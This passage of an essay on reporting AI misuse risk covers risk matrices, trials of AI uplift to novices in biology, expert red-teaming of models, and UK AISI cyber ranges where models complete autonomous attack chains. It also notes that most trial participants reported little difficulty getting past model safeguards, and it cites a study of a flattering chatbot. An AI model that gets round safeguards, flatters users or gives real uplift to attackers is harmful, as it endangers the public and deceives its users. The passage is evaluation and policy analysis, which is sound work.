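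- **Ties:** very different risks can receive the same rating. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.
- **Reversals:** a smaller risk can receive a higher rating than a larger one.
- **Poor guidance on spending:** the categories are not enough to show where money for reducing risk would do most good.
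- **Ambiguity:** two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk, because they have to interpret the categories for themselves.

Krisper retells one of Cox's examples of a reversal, in which a military standard is applied to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. The other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, but the standard rates severity by the size of each spill. It therefore rates the frequent leak "medium" and the weekly one "high", although the frequent leak releases more than five times as much fuel.

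Reversals are a particular problem when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, a matrix divides each into two categories at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. An event with a frequency of 0.35 and a severity of 0.40 is in the lower half on both axes, so the matrix rates it "low", and its risk is 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14. An event with a frequency of 0.05 and a severity of 0.70 is rated "medium", but its risk is only 0.035. Every "medium" event here is less risky than every "low" one, so the matrix ranks them less accurately than random choice would.

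AI misuse may well follow this pattern. In the three worked cells above, novices make many attempts that would each do less damage if they succeeded, while a state makes few attempts that could do much more.

However, some of Cox's results don't apply to a table of attackers and access routes. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's central theorem, which limits where the ratings can go. If every risk in the top category is to be greater than every risk in the bottom category, no top cell can share an edge with a bottom cell. With two further conditions, a three-by-three matrix with three colours has only one valid arrangement.

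The proof requires both axes to be quantities whose product is the risk. Attacker classes and access routes are not quantities, and an author can list them in any order, so a matrix of them can have "very low" beside "high" without being inconsistent. For example, novices may get a lot of help from a public product with weak filters but have almost no chance of stealing the weights.

Reversals can still enter such a table if the assessor takes each cell's rating from a likelihood-and-severity matrix. Participants in the workshop that Caputo and colleagues describe favoured such matrices or graphs where numbers are available, but also wanted each category to correspond to quantitative measures. An assessor can avoid reversals by estimating the added harm directly and then choosing a word for it.

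Any matrix that uses words can give very different risks the same rating. If the upper limit for "low" is 20, cells of 19 and 0.02 are both "low", although one is nearly a thousand times the other. When Vatanpour and colleagues put twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit into a matrix, the observed risks in the "low" category ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference.

The study by Vatanpour and colleagues also helps show how much Cox's criticism matters in practice. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), which is the condition under which matrices should perform worst. Even so, the matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones, and the researchers found a reversal only after generating additional data points from a fitted curve. They recommend that organisations keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not let the ratings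 alone determine them. The study covered one small set of diseases and relied on judgement to score severity, so the results might be different for misuse risks.

Ties and ambiguity are also problems for a single verdict, probably more than for a matrix, because the reader has no other ratings that might show a difference between two models rated "low". In either format, a developer with enough evidence to estimate a numerical range could reduce the problem by publishing one beside each verbal rating.

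## What evidence exists for each attacker class

Only the novice row of a matrix has enough evidence to support a numerical range, and that range is wide. Developers' judgements about expert teams depend heavily on a few specialists, and all the evidence about state programmes is indirect.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial yet of whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told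 them which materials to choose.

Three of the tasks formed a core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 with internet only (6.6%). With so few completions, three more in the AI group would have raised its success rate from 0.79 times the internet group's to 1.38 times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

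Most of the other results favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. In an analysis it had not planned in advance, the team combined all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could plausibly have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

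AI may have helped so little because laboratory work depends on manual skills that people learn better by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models also often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they found that incorrect advice was frequent and that a lack of practical skill was probably not the only obstacle.

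These two explanations have different implications for newer models, because a better model can stop giving wrong advice but can't practise a technique for the user. If wrong advice was the main problem, a model from 2026 might help novices considerably more than this trial suggests. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Novices with written problems

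*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. The team, mostly from SecureBio and Scale AI, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

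The 4.16 figure appears to be a ratio of odds rather than of accuracies. The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%. The laboratory trial's 1.4 is a ratio of success rates, so comparing it directly with 4.16 somewhat exaggerates the difference between the studies.

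On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. Expert virologists scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this doesn't show that a novice with AI is as good as an expert with AI. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as well as they could.

Some of the tasks had small samples. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written tests, each answering questions with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and did the coding and design tasks, typically one each.

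The advantage disappeared on one set of tasks, where novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. For that set, the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper it was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for information, which is where AI might have helped most. They also acknowledge problems with the test, including a missing section in the instructions.

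### One cell for two results

Both studies can be right because answering a question correctly is different from carrying out a procedure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares them and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

Neither multiplying nor averaging the two effects gives the uplift for a whole project. The laboratory participants had to work out their own procedures, so their results already include some of the benefit of better information, and multiplying would count that benefit twice. Averaging would be wrong because a strong plan doesn't make up for a failed experiment.

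A cell based on these studies could say:

Novices using mid-2025 models without filters did much better on written problems. In the laboratory, the models probably gave them a modest gain, but the evidence is consistent with anything from a quarter less success to 2.6 times as much. The tests did not cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or carrying out an attack.

The cell covers the access routes without filters because the laboratory trial had no filters. The cell for a public product would be harder to fill in. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly limited misuse. But the figure comes from participants' written accounts of their experience, not from a test of the filters, and the models date from 2025.

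No published laboratory trial of novices appears to have used a 2026 model. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes two newer uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on planning a catastrophic biological attack. According to *CB Threat Models*, graders in the planning trial found no plan that both showed high uplift from the model and could credibly be carried out. A developer rating the risk from novices using a current model therefore has to extrapolate from laboratory trials of older models or from written plans.

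Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, the threshold for less skilled attackers. This doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, which used weaker models and could not rule out a substantial effect even from those. But readers should be able to see that the rating for Mythos 5.1 is partly a judgement.

### Expert teams

Outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but were less satisfied with how the company reached this conclusion. They found that it depended mostly on red-teaming, in which people probe a model for dangerous abilities, and on the experts' view that the model lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

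Few people are qualified to judge whether a model can match a world-leading specialist, so a small panel is partly unavoidable. But on a panel of three, one expert changing their mind can turn a unanimous opinion into a split one. A developer could at least publish how many experts it asked and how much they disagreed.

Anthropic also used automated tests, which don't depend on opinion but can underestimate a model. In one test of RNA sequence design, human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens, the small units of text that models process. The reviewers estimated that the humans had between two and ten times as many resources as the model. They recommended that Anthropic give the model more computing power and report how its score changes.

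The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. Anthropic had given outside evaluators a near-final version of the model to check for other dangers, such as its ability to act autonomously. The reviewers had only the public evidence, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the test results.

Even a correct finding on CB-2 would leave much of the expert row blank, because it doesn't cover how much a model helps a team that already has good scientists. Anthropic's experts found that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, tended to overcomplicate plans and couldn't reliably tell which approaches were workable. These weaknesses would matter less to a competent team, which could discard the bad suggestions.

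Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that their participants may not have known enough to recognise wrong answers or ask useful follow-up questions. They note that AI systems have sped up the work of trained researchers. Experts could therefore gain more from AI in the laboratory than novices, contrary to what Google DeepMind's policy might suggest. A trial that gave AI to half of a group of expert teams working on a harmless project would help settle this, but no developer appears to have published one that is large enough.

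For expert teams, current models probably can't replace a world-leading specialist, and nobody has measured how much they help competent scientists.

### State programmes

Researchers cannot run a randomised trial of AI's effect on states' weapons programmes. Volunteers with doctorates could stand in for a state's scientists, but a study could not reproduce the state's secret data, test sites or years of funding. Researchers also wouldn't know what the programme could already do, so they would have no baseline. Developers have to use expert judgement, tests of the model alone and records of misuse instead.

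The laboratory trial of novices provided a rare chance to check expert judgement against an observed outcome. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report that respondents expected 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the core sequence. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Respondents overestimated how well both groups would do and predicted a large benefit from AI that the trial didn't find.

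One trial with nine successes shows that a well-informed panel can be wrong about a fairly specific question on novices, but it can't show that experts generally exaggerate the effects of AI. Estimates of what AI adds to a secret state programme are probably less reliable, and nobody will publish the results that would correct them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. It built simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to complete a long chain of steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's separate tests of individual skills are less demanding. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks in those tests. No model could complete any of those expert-level tasks before April 2025.

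In AISI's results from May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten, the first time any model had done so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, since three successes are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. There are newer models than these. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 matched or beat the cyber performance of Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview.

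The simulated networks are easier to attack than well-protected real ones. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI says the ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. A state agency's targets may have all three.

These results are also more informative about weaker attackers than about states. A model that can do 20 hours of skilled work gives an amateur an ability they lacked, whereas an intelligence service already employs people who can do that work. The service might work faster or attack more targets at once with the model, but AISI's success rates don't measure either effect. An assessor who used those rates to rate the state row would also have to estimate what the service could do without the model.

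AISI's results also affect how soon the state row needs updating, because a state can use openly released models without stealing anything. In July, the institute reported that open-weight models had narrowed their lag behind leading models, which was 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests. It cautioned that this trend didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

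Records of misuse, such as Anthropic's September threat report, show what people have attempted, which no trial can establish. The espionage group in the company's earlier study of banned accounts at least ran the kind of operation a state might run.

Anthropic can report only what it detects on its own systems. If a state ran stolen or openly released model weights on its own computers, Anthropic would have no record of it. When Anthropic blocks an account, it also can't see whether the attacker's plan would have worked. Investigators have to infer from conversations who was behind an account, which is difficult if a government uses a criminal group or a private contractor.

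For cyber misuse, the cell for state attackers could therefore list growing ability to carry out attacks autonomously, with unknown uplift for agencies with skilled staff. For biological weapons, the accurate rating may be "unknown". A developer that has to make a decision can add its best estimate, but should label it as a judgement.

### When no evidence of harm means low risk

According to the research group Epoch AI, sceptics of the warnings about Mythos Preview have pointed out that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber tests and that its release caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but only weak evidence that the risk is low.

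Two years without an extra major biological attack caused by AI would do very little to distinguish a rate of one per decade from one per century. If AI caused one such attack every ten years on average, a two-year period would still pass without one about 82% of the time. At one per century, the figure would be 98%.

A negative result is more reassuring when the study would probably have detected an effect. The laboratory trial's interval makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled novices' success at a typical task. The trial also found no significant difference in the core sequence, but it would probably have missed a doubling there.

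Some historical evidence supports a low estimate of how many experts will attempt a biological attack, but not of the uplift AI would give those who do. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, while biological attacks remain extremely rare. This suggests that few people with the skills want to use them for an attack. But if AI gave the same skills to people who already had the motive, the past rarity of attacks would be weak evidence that they would stay rare.

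The same article quotes Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who says that the operational side of bioweapon development is less well understood than the laboratory work. Most tests cover the laboratory work. A low score on those tests can't justify a low risk rating for untested stages, so a matrix needs separate entries for "low" and "not assessed".

### Tagging cells with STREAM

Readers could more easily see such gaps if each cell had a short tag describing its evidence. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, provide a useful starting point. STREAM is a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which its creators developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its checklist has six parts:

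- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test concerns, and what result would confirm or rule out a worrying ability.
- **Test construction:** how many questions there were, and who graded the answers and how.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, and how they tried to get its best performance.
- **Model performance:** the scores and their uncertainty.
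- **Baseline:** how people performed on the same test, or why a human comparison was not suitable.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what would prove it wrong, and whether anyone disagreed.

The full checklist is too long for a table cell, but a developer could put a few of its items in the tag and the rest in an appendix. Tags for biological misuse might look like this:

| Cell | Evidence | Comparison | What would change the rating |
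|---|---|---|---|
| **Novices, no filters** | A laboratory trial and written tests with 2025 models | Novices with internet only | A larger laboratory trial with a current model |
| **Expert teams, no filters** | A few specialists' opinions and automated tests of Mythos 5.1 | A world-leading specialist | A trial with expert teams, or an outside check of the unpublished results |
| **State programmes, stolen weights** | Expert judgement only | Unknown | Reliable intelligence on how a programme uses AI |

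The last column is most useful if the developer fills it in before testing. STREAM asks for these conditions and whether the developer registered them in advance, because otherwise a developer can easily decide that an unwelcome result doesn't count. Tags would also show when several cells depend on the same test, which readers can't tell from the ratings alone.

STREAM covers how well developers report their tests, so a developer could answer every question and still have run a poor test. The first version is designed for benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for a model, and has only preliminary guidance on trials with people. It would need adapting for records of misuse and for expert judgements about states, where there may be no test to describe.

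### How much detail is safe

The objection to publishing all this is that details of a test might give attackers useful technical information (an information hazard) or draw their attention to a method they hadn't considered (an attention hazard).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out how its members, which are AI developers, think about this. It proposes three levels of disclosure:

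| Audience | What developers would share |
|---|---|
| **The public** | Methods in outline, participants' backgrounds, models tested, main findings, overall risk levels and limitations |
| **Trusted networks**, such as governments and selected researchers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of results |
| **Those responsible for managing the risk** | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

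Most of a matrix would fit in the public tier. The Forum supports publishing overall risk levels before and after safeguards, and the expertise of test participants. An entry such as "expert teams, vetted access: moderate" gives much less detail than a fully specified threat model, which would presumably identify the weapon and the steps needed to make it. The public matrix can leave out the pathogen and the step where a model helps most.

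Access routes are more sensitive than attacker classes, because an attacker could learn from a high rating for one kind of contractor account where to apply for a job. Anthropic showed such caution when it redacted one route in its February report. The Forum would keep a specific weakness private until the developer has fixed it, or for a set period such as 12 months. During that time, a developer could combine the affected route with others in a broader column, such as all uses with some filters off, and publish the separate rating later.

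If a developer left only its worst ratings blank, readers would soon learn that a blank meant "high". The developer would do better to publish a rating for every broad cell and withhold sensitive evidence according to a rule fixed in advance.

The rule could require more evidence for low ratings than for high ones. The Forum reports that some experts want greater transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that claim and because the results are less likely to help an attacker. When a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer might publish little more than the overall risk level.

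McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing evidence that must stay private to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including that body's statement in the public report. A tag could then read "evidence withheld, checked by AISI". The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab might also be able to do such checks. However, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to the lab, twice its government funding, so readers would want to know how independent its judgements of those companies were.

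Developers can also publish more if they design tests around harmless substitutes. The Forum recommends restricting the detailed methods of uplift studies, but it helped fund the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, who published their methods at length. Participants produced a stand-in virus with a fluorescent marker, and an advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts authorised publication.

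A public matrix can therefore probably be about as detailed as Heron's, with a few broad attacker classes and access routes, and a rating and short evidence tag in each cell. Ratings for particular pathogens, stages of an attack or unrepaired filters belong in a restricted version. The public would lose some important information, such as whether a low rating for expert teams applies to every weapon the developer considered or only to most of them. But an attacker would learn little from the broad version, since it is already widely known that stolen weights have no filters and that vetted users face fewer restrictions.

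## What experiments show about readers of summary and detailed formats

No published experiment appears to have compared a single verdict on AI misuse risk with a matrix. The nearest AI studies tested short summaries or warning labels, so most of the relevant evidence comes from research on food, hospitals, medicines and floods. This evidence may not transfer well, because shoppers have some idea whether a food is good for them, while few readers of an AI risk statement have any experience to check a rating for biological attacks against.

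The results also depend on what researchers measure. A format can help people rank options without helping them choose well, and people may prefer a format they use less accurately.

### Labels and cards for AI systems

The closest comparison is in *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), which tested a short card about an AI system's risks and benefits against a longer report. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. In all three groups, people on average finished their tasks faster and did them better with the card. Developers rated the card's usability 67 out of 100 and the report's 59.

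The card covers several risks and benefits, so it is closer to a compact table than to a one-word rating. The result is a good reason to shorten a long report, but either a verdict or a matrix would be shorter. Some participants found even the card too simple for complex decisions.

Other AI studies have found that labels can change people's opinions without much effect on their behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. A plain notice that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. A warning about the flattery lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations, a small change, but the warnings had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025)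 found that people thought more detailed labels on AI-generated images were more transparent but engaged with the images no differently.

By contrast, warnings that appeared during a chat in *Safety Nudges* (2026) made people examine individual answers more carefully. Their overall trust in chatbots stayed about the same, so a survey that measured only trust would have missed the effect.

A developer therefore can't conclude that a matrix works just because readers call it clear. The same caution applies to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents AI test results in a plain summary for officials and a more technical version for researchers. People who tried it in interviews were generally positive, and one said it saved a huge amount of time, but the interviews didn't test whether they understood the results better.

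### Finding a fact

Most people can find an entry in a simple risk matrix. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments with 2,699 UK adults. Participants read about one or two imaginary flood risks, either in a matrix of likelihood and impact or in a short text. In the first experiment, they answered eight basic questions, such as which risk had the greater impact. Those given a standard matrix got 6.80 right on average, and those given the text got 6.48.

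That is reassuring for anyone who worries that a table will confuse the public, but each flood matrix showed only one or two risks. The matrix for the invented model Heron has nine ratings, each with a short explanation, so readers would have more to search through and more chances to look in the wrong place.

Tables of numbers have also helped readers in research on medicines. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed the Drug Facts Box, a one-page table that gives figures for a drug's benefits and harms. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, reports that in randomised trials, people given the box understood more and made better-informed choices than people given standard drug information.

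It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the table. *Risk communication in tables versus text* points out that one experiment compared fact boxes with official American leaflets, which were long and hard to understand and contained different information about benefits and harms. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that a German group writing a guideline on health information found only two small trials, both favourable, and made no clear recommendation.

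A test of a verdict against a matrix would have the same difficulty. The matrix gives a rating for expert teams and the verdict doesn't, so people with the matrix will obviously do better on questions about expert teams. It would be more informative to test whether people with the verdict realise what is missing. Someone who reads "low misuse risk" has understood it if they say they can't tell how much risk comes from expert teams, but not if they confidently answer "low".

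### Ranking options

The best evidence for a single grade comes from food packaging. Egnell, Talati and colleagues (2018), in *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels*, asked 12,015 people in twelve countries to rank three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality. Participants ranked them first without a label, then with one of five randomly assigned labels. The table shows the odds of a greater improvement with each label relative to Reference Intakes, the least effective one.

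| Label | What it shows | Odds of a greater improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Nutri-Score** | One coloured grade for the whole product | 3.07 |
| **Multiple Traffic Lights** | A separate colour for each nutrient | 1.77 |
| **Health Star Rating** | One star rating for the whole product | 1.37 |
| **Warning symbol** | A warning when a nutrient exceeds a healthy level | 1.28 |
| **Reference Intakes** | Figures for each nutrient, without colours | 1 |

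Nutri-Score did best in every country. For cakes, it raised the number of correct rankings by 229%, compared with 143% for the traffic lights and 17% for Reference Intakes.

The Health Star Rating also gives each product a single grade, but it did worse than the traffic lights, probably because it lacks colour. Only 57% of the people who saw the stars remembered them, against 72% for the traffic lights. Among people who remembered their label, the two performed about equally well. Reference Intakes did not perform well even though 73% of people remembered them. Egnell and colleagues attribute Nutri-Score's success to its combination of familiar colours and a single grade.

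The task also suited Nutri-Score. Participants had to rank products by overall nutritional quality, which is what the label shows, and the researchers had chosen products that clearly differed. A person who has to avoid salt would need the separate ratings. A single grade might therefore help a minister who wants to know which of two AI models is riskier overall, if the grades differ and the developers calculated them the same way. It would be much less useful to a security officer choosing between safeguards.

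The flood experiments offer less support for matrices. As well as the basic questions, participants answered 18 harder ones, such as which of two risks had fallen more after the local government took action. In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix got 7.60 right on average and people with the text got 7.21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The text also gave both likelihood and impact, so this result compares two detailed formats, neither of which resembled a single verdict.

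The numbers on the scale made a much bigger difference. In the second experiment, the researchers told all participants that each level of likelihood or impact was five times the one below it. Scores averaged 7.61 among participants who saw the levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and 10.39 among those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. People who read a text with the 1-to-625 scale and a separate key averaged 10.91, almost as high as the best matrix group (11.05) and well above people who had the 1-to-5 scale in a standard matrix with the same kind of key (7.60).

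An author who wants readers to compare risks accurately should therefore probably focus on the scale before the layout. But even the best group got only about 61% of the harder questions right, so some readers of a well-designed matrix would still misjudge how far apart two ratings are.

### Choosing well

Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2006) asked 303 working-age adults to choose between hospitals in three experiments, published in full as *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (2007). People who received less information understood the important facts about cost and quality better, and more of them chose a higher-quality hospital. The results were particularly strong for people less comfortable with numbers. The 2006 conference summary doesn't give effect sizes.

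In another of the experiments, the researchers made only the most important measure easier to evaluate, and this also led to better choices. Emphasising the most important cell in a matrix, without removing the others, might therefore help readers.

A later Dutch study, *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information* (Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues, 2012), found almost no harm from extra detail. Its 414 participants received 3, 7, 11 or 15 facts about each of three hospitals. In the groups with 3, 7 and 11 facts, 97% chose the best hospital, and in the group with 15 facts 99% did. Average scores on five comprehension questions ranged from 3.8 to 4.1, and the group with 15 facts scored highest.

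Zwijnenberg and colleagues think the difference may lie in how hard the choice was. In their study, one hospital was as good as or better than the others on every measure, so a person could read a few rows at random and still choose correctly. In the study by Peters and colleagues, the best hospital was also the most expensive, and the group with more detail saw nine facts about each hospital instead of five. Participants had to weigh quality against price and ignore irrelevant facts.

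If this explanation is right, readers should have little trouble comparing two AI models across nine cells when one has lower risk ratings in all of them. They should have more trouble when one model is safer in the hands of novices and the other is safer in the hands of states. A single verdict spares readers from weighing these risks because the author has already weighed them. A buyer who cares mainly about spies could then choose the wrong model without knowing that the verdict involved a tradeoff.

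Readers' own requests are a poor guide to how much detail they will use. In the Dutch study, people given seven facts found the information more useful than people given three did, but understood it slightly less well. In the interviews in *How do healthcare consumers process and evaluate comparative healthcare information?*, people called many facts important but rarely used them to decide. Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett write in *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care* that people often ask for more information although they can use only a limited number of facts at once.

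Outside an experiment, many people never look at the information. *Perspective of potential patients on the hospital volume-outcome relationship* cites a systematic review that found that publishing data on the quality of care may make little or no long-term difference to which services people use. German hospitals have had to publish quality reports since 2005, but few members of the public know about them. Readers could likewise miss a matrix on page 90 of a risk report, however carefully it is designed.

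Better understanding doesn't necessarily change a decision either. Sutherland and colleagues asked participants whether a city should spend money on making a flood less likely or less damaging. Participants slightly preferred to reduce the damage, and the format didn't affect this preference.

### Trusting the source

The food research shows why a developer shouldn't choose a format by asking readers which one they like. In *Consumers’ Perceptions of Five Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (Talati, Egnell and colleagues, 2019), 12,015 people in the same twelve countries each rated one of the five labels for qualities such as trust and ease of understanding. The traffic lights received the most favourable ratings, although Nutri-Score had helped people rank the food more accurately. People may trust a label more when they can see what went into it, even if they use it less accurately.

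In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust, as developers might fear. The study used statistics about COVID-19 and involved 10,519 people. Giving a range instead of a single figure lowered trust in the figure slightly at most, and had no effect on trust in its source.

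*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, with topics that included contested ones such as climate change and immigration. Participants' existing beliefs affected how far they trusted the facts but not how they responded to uncertainty about them.

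Average results can hide disagreement between readers. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a range confused less-educated women and lowered their trust, while more-educated women accepted it more readily.

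These findings suggest that a developer could add a range or the words "very uncertain" to a rating without losing much trust. They are less certain to apply when the developer sells the model it is rating, because readers might see a wide range either as a sign of honesty or as an excuse to release the model anyway.

More trust isn't always better, because a reader who fully trusts a mistaken "low" rating is worse off than one who doubts it. A format should help readers trust well-supported ratings more than poorly supported ones. None of these studies tested whether a format does this for AI risk.

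### What readers take "low" to mean

People can disagree widely about what probability a phrase means, even when they use such phrases in their work. Sutherland and colleagues mention intelligence analysts who interpreted "serious possibility" as anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Nobody appears to have measured the range of interpretations for "low" in a statement about AI misuse. It may be at least as wide, because readers also have to guess whether "low" refers to the chance of an attack, the damage or both.

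The UK's National Risk Register, a government list of dangers such as floods and attacks, gives a numerical range for each level of likelihood. Its lowest category covers anything below 1 in 500, and the next covers 1 to 5 in 500. That scale would be too coarse for AI misuse because it would put a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills thousands of people in the same category as a one in a million chance.

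The flood experiments also suggest that readers will misjudge how much the risk differs between ratings. Suppose "very low" stands for a relative risk of 1, "low" for 5 and "moderate" for 25. The step from "low" to "moderate" then adds five times as much risk as the step from "very low" to "low", but a reader who sees only the words has no reason to think so. When Anthropic changed a rating from "very low" to "low", readers could not tell whether the risk had risen by 10% or tenfold.

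A scale on which each number is a multiple of the last, such as 1, 5 and 25, would show how far apart the levels are, in a verdict as well as in a matrix. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that exact-looking numbers can make a rough judgement seem better founded than it is, although they consider vague language the greater danger. A developer reporting AI misuse risk could limit numbers to cases where the evidence supports a range, which at present means the novice row.

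### Professional readers

Most of these experiments tested the public, but many readers of AI risk statements are officials, security staff or specialists. Research in medicine gives some idea of how professionals use summaries. The best-known format is the summary of findings table, which lists a review's main results with a rating of how certain they are. It appears near the start of many Cochrane reviews, a widely used series of medical evidence reviews.

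One trial in *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, a review about people who write clinical guidelines, compared Cochrane reviews with and without such a table:

| Task | Without the table | With the table | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Find the risk for untreated patients** | 4 minutes | 1.5 minutes | Yes |
| **Find the risk for treated patients** | 2.8 minutes | 1.3 minutes | No |
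| **Identify the important outcomes** | 33% succeeded | 53% succeeded | No |

The table clearly saved time on one task. It may also have helped readers see which outcomes mattered, but the trial was too small to show this. The comparison suggests that a security officer could find the rating for stolen weights faster in a matrix than in a long report. It doesn't show that the officer would make a better decision, or that a single verdict would be worse for someone who needs only the overall rating.

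Professional knowledge doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand a format. *Assessing and presenting summaries of evidence in Cochrane Reviews* reports that health professionals may find statistics hardly any easier than consumers do, even in a summary table. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when both scales were logarithmic. A virologist could similarly understand the threat well and still misread a table of risk by attacker class and access route.

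Experience with the particular format may help more. In the flood experiments, people who were used to risk matrices did comparatively well with the standard design. But that experience could also mislead a reader of AI risk statements. A conventional matrix puts the worst risks in one corner, and an experienced risk manager might look for them in the same corner of a table of attackers and access routes, even though position in that table doesn't indicate severity.

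### An experiment on misuse-risk statements

Researchers could test the formats directly at modest cost. They would need a group of ordinary adults and a group of professionals who might use these risk statements, including officials, corporate buyers, security staff and journalists. They would analyse the groups separately, because a format that suits a regulator might not suit a newspaper reader.

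The researchers would invent several AI models and estimate the added harm in every cell for each of them. From the same estimates, they would produce three statements about each model:

- a single verdict in one sentence;
- a matrix with three attacker classes and three access routes;
- a layered statement, which puts the verdict above the matrix and gives the rule that connects them.

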